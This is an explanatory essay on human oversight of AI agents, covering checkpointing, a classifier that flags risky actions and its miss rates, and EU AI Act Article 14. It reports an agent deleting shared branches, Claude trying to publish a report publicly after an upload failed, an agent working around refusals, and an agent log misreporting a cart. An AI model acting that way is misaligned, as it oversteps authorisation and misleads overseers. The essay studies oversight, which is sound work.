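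Checking an agent's work partway through a task reduces the number of steps that have to be redone after a mistake. If an agent makes a mistake at a random step of a 30-step task, a person who checks only at the end has to redo about 15 steps on average. Checking every 10 steps reduces this to about 5. This assumes that the steps can be redone. If a step can't be undone, such as sending an email, the check has to come before it.

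People also have to recognise the mistake when they look. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) presents a display that sets out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster with it than with the existing display, but their overall accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

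In an earlier study by the same team, a participant using an agent to order a pizza added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two. Supervisors who read only the agent's account can therefore be wrong about what it has done. Hossain and colleagues avoid this by taking their facts from a separate recorder.

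Agents also have to respond properly to an interruption. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which agents receive corrections and changed goals partway through web tasks. The benchmark tests how the agent responds, but not whether a person would have noticed the problem in time.

### What makes an agent harder to stop than a car

A car's emergency braking system performs one kind of action with a predictable effect. A coding agent might delete a file, change a password and publish a document within a minute, and judging each action requires different knowledge. Practice at spotting a bad deletion won't necessarily help someone spot a bad permission change.

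Braking also has a measurable threshold, such as the time left before a collision. No similar measurement can show whether a deletion is dangerous, because that depends on what the user wanted. In one incident that Anthropic recorded, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of development in a code project). The agent deleted branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only local copies.

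An agent's actions can have effects outside the system the person controls. Stopping the agent doesn't recall a message it has sent, and a job it has started on another computer may keep running. In one case, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt. If the report had been published, deleting it later would not have removed any copies others had made.

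Agents can also act too quickly for people to follow. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people watched agents operate a screen, with the agent's plan in one panel and its actions in another. Eight participants switched between the panels and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. Running several agents makes this worse. An engineer in Anthropic's customer story *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when necessary. If four agents each act every 10 seconds, a person watching all of them has an average of 2.5 seconds for each action.

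Refusing an action may not stop an agent from pursuing the same goal another way, whereas overriding an automatic brake deals with that braking event. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes an interviewee who refused several requests, then watched the agent try another approach and could not tell whether it still respected the limit.

Most of a software agent's work can wait, unlike a car's. For example, a customer database clean-up can start an hour late without harm. Delay therefore adds little to the expected loss, so asking first makes sense wherever a mistake would be permanent. The main drawback is that asking takes up the person's attention.

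### Asking only before serious actions

An agent could save the user's attention by asking only before actions that are irreversible or far-reaching. Such actions seem to be rare. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents built on its models appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 250 actions would ask about two of them.

However, Claude made that estimate from individual calls, and Anthropic could not reconstruct the longer sequences they belonged to. Deleting a backup, for example, might not count as serious when judged alone. Reversible actions can also do harm before anyone reverses them, such as when an agent briefly makes a private folder public.

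The proposal therefore depends on classifying actions correctly. Auto mode gives some idea of how hard this is, because its classifier looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier needlessly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

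In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to, so better detection of dangerous commands would not fix the problem. For example, "Clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, does not clearly authorise overwriting the project's history.

The chance of stopping a harmful action is roughly the chance that the classifier flags it multiplied by the chance that the person then refuses it.

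| Arrangement | Calculation | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything, after 50 or more prompts | 0.05 | 5% |
| Ask only about flagged actions, with attention as good as early in a session | 0.83 × 0.17 | 14% |
| Ask only about flagged actions, and show the consequences | 0.83 × 0.76 | 63% |
| Block every flagged action | 0.83 | 83% |

The numbers come from different experiments with different tasks, so only the large differences between them are meaningful. The 14% in the second row is about the same as the 13.6% of commands that Anthropic's testers refused across all session lengths. On these figures, showing fewer prompts improves safety very little unless the remaining prompts are also clearer. People who rarely see a prompt might pay more attention than the testers did, but none of these experiments tested that.

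Blocking stops the most harmful actions but also stops some useful ones. When an action is blocked, auto mode returns the refusal to Claude, which looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, where this classifier's miss rate would be hard to accept.

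A prompt can also let the person edit an action, not just approve or reject it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon agent service that has simple confirmation for straightforward cases and a "return of control" that lets the person change the details first. In the database example, the manager could replace the date of the last update with the date of the last purchase and let the agent continue.

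### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets requirements for human oversight of high-risk AI systems. An agent that ranks job applicants would generally be high-risk, but a coding agent is not high-risk merely because it can delete a database. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

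Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
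- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The Article generally requires neither approval before each action nor a minimum time to respond, so both designs can comply. This fits Anthropic's argument that requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. But a stop button alone may not be enough. If an agent has already sent rejection emails to job applicants, nobody can fully reverse its output. An agent that stops halfway through moving records between two databases may leave both incomplete rather than in a safe state.

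It is still unclear how strictly regulators will read "effectively". People who approve prompts by habit have the power to override, but the experiments suggest that they often don't have effective control.

The Article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate. Separate checks matter because two people who share a misunderstanding can miss the same error, as pairs of pilots have done.
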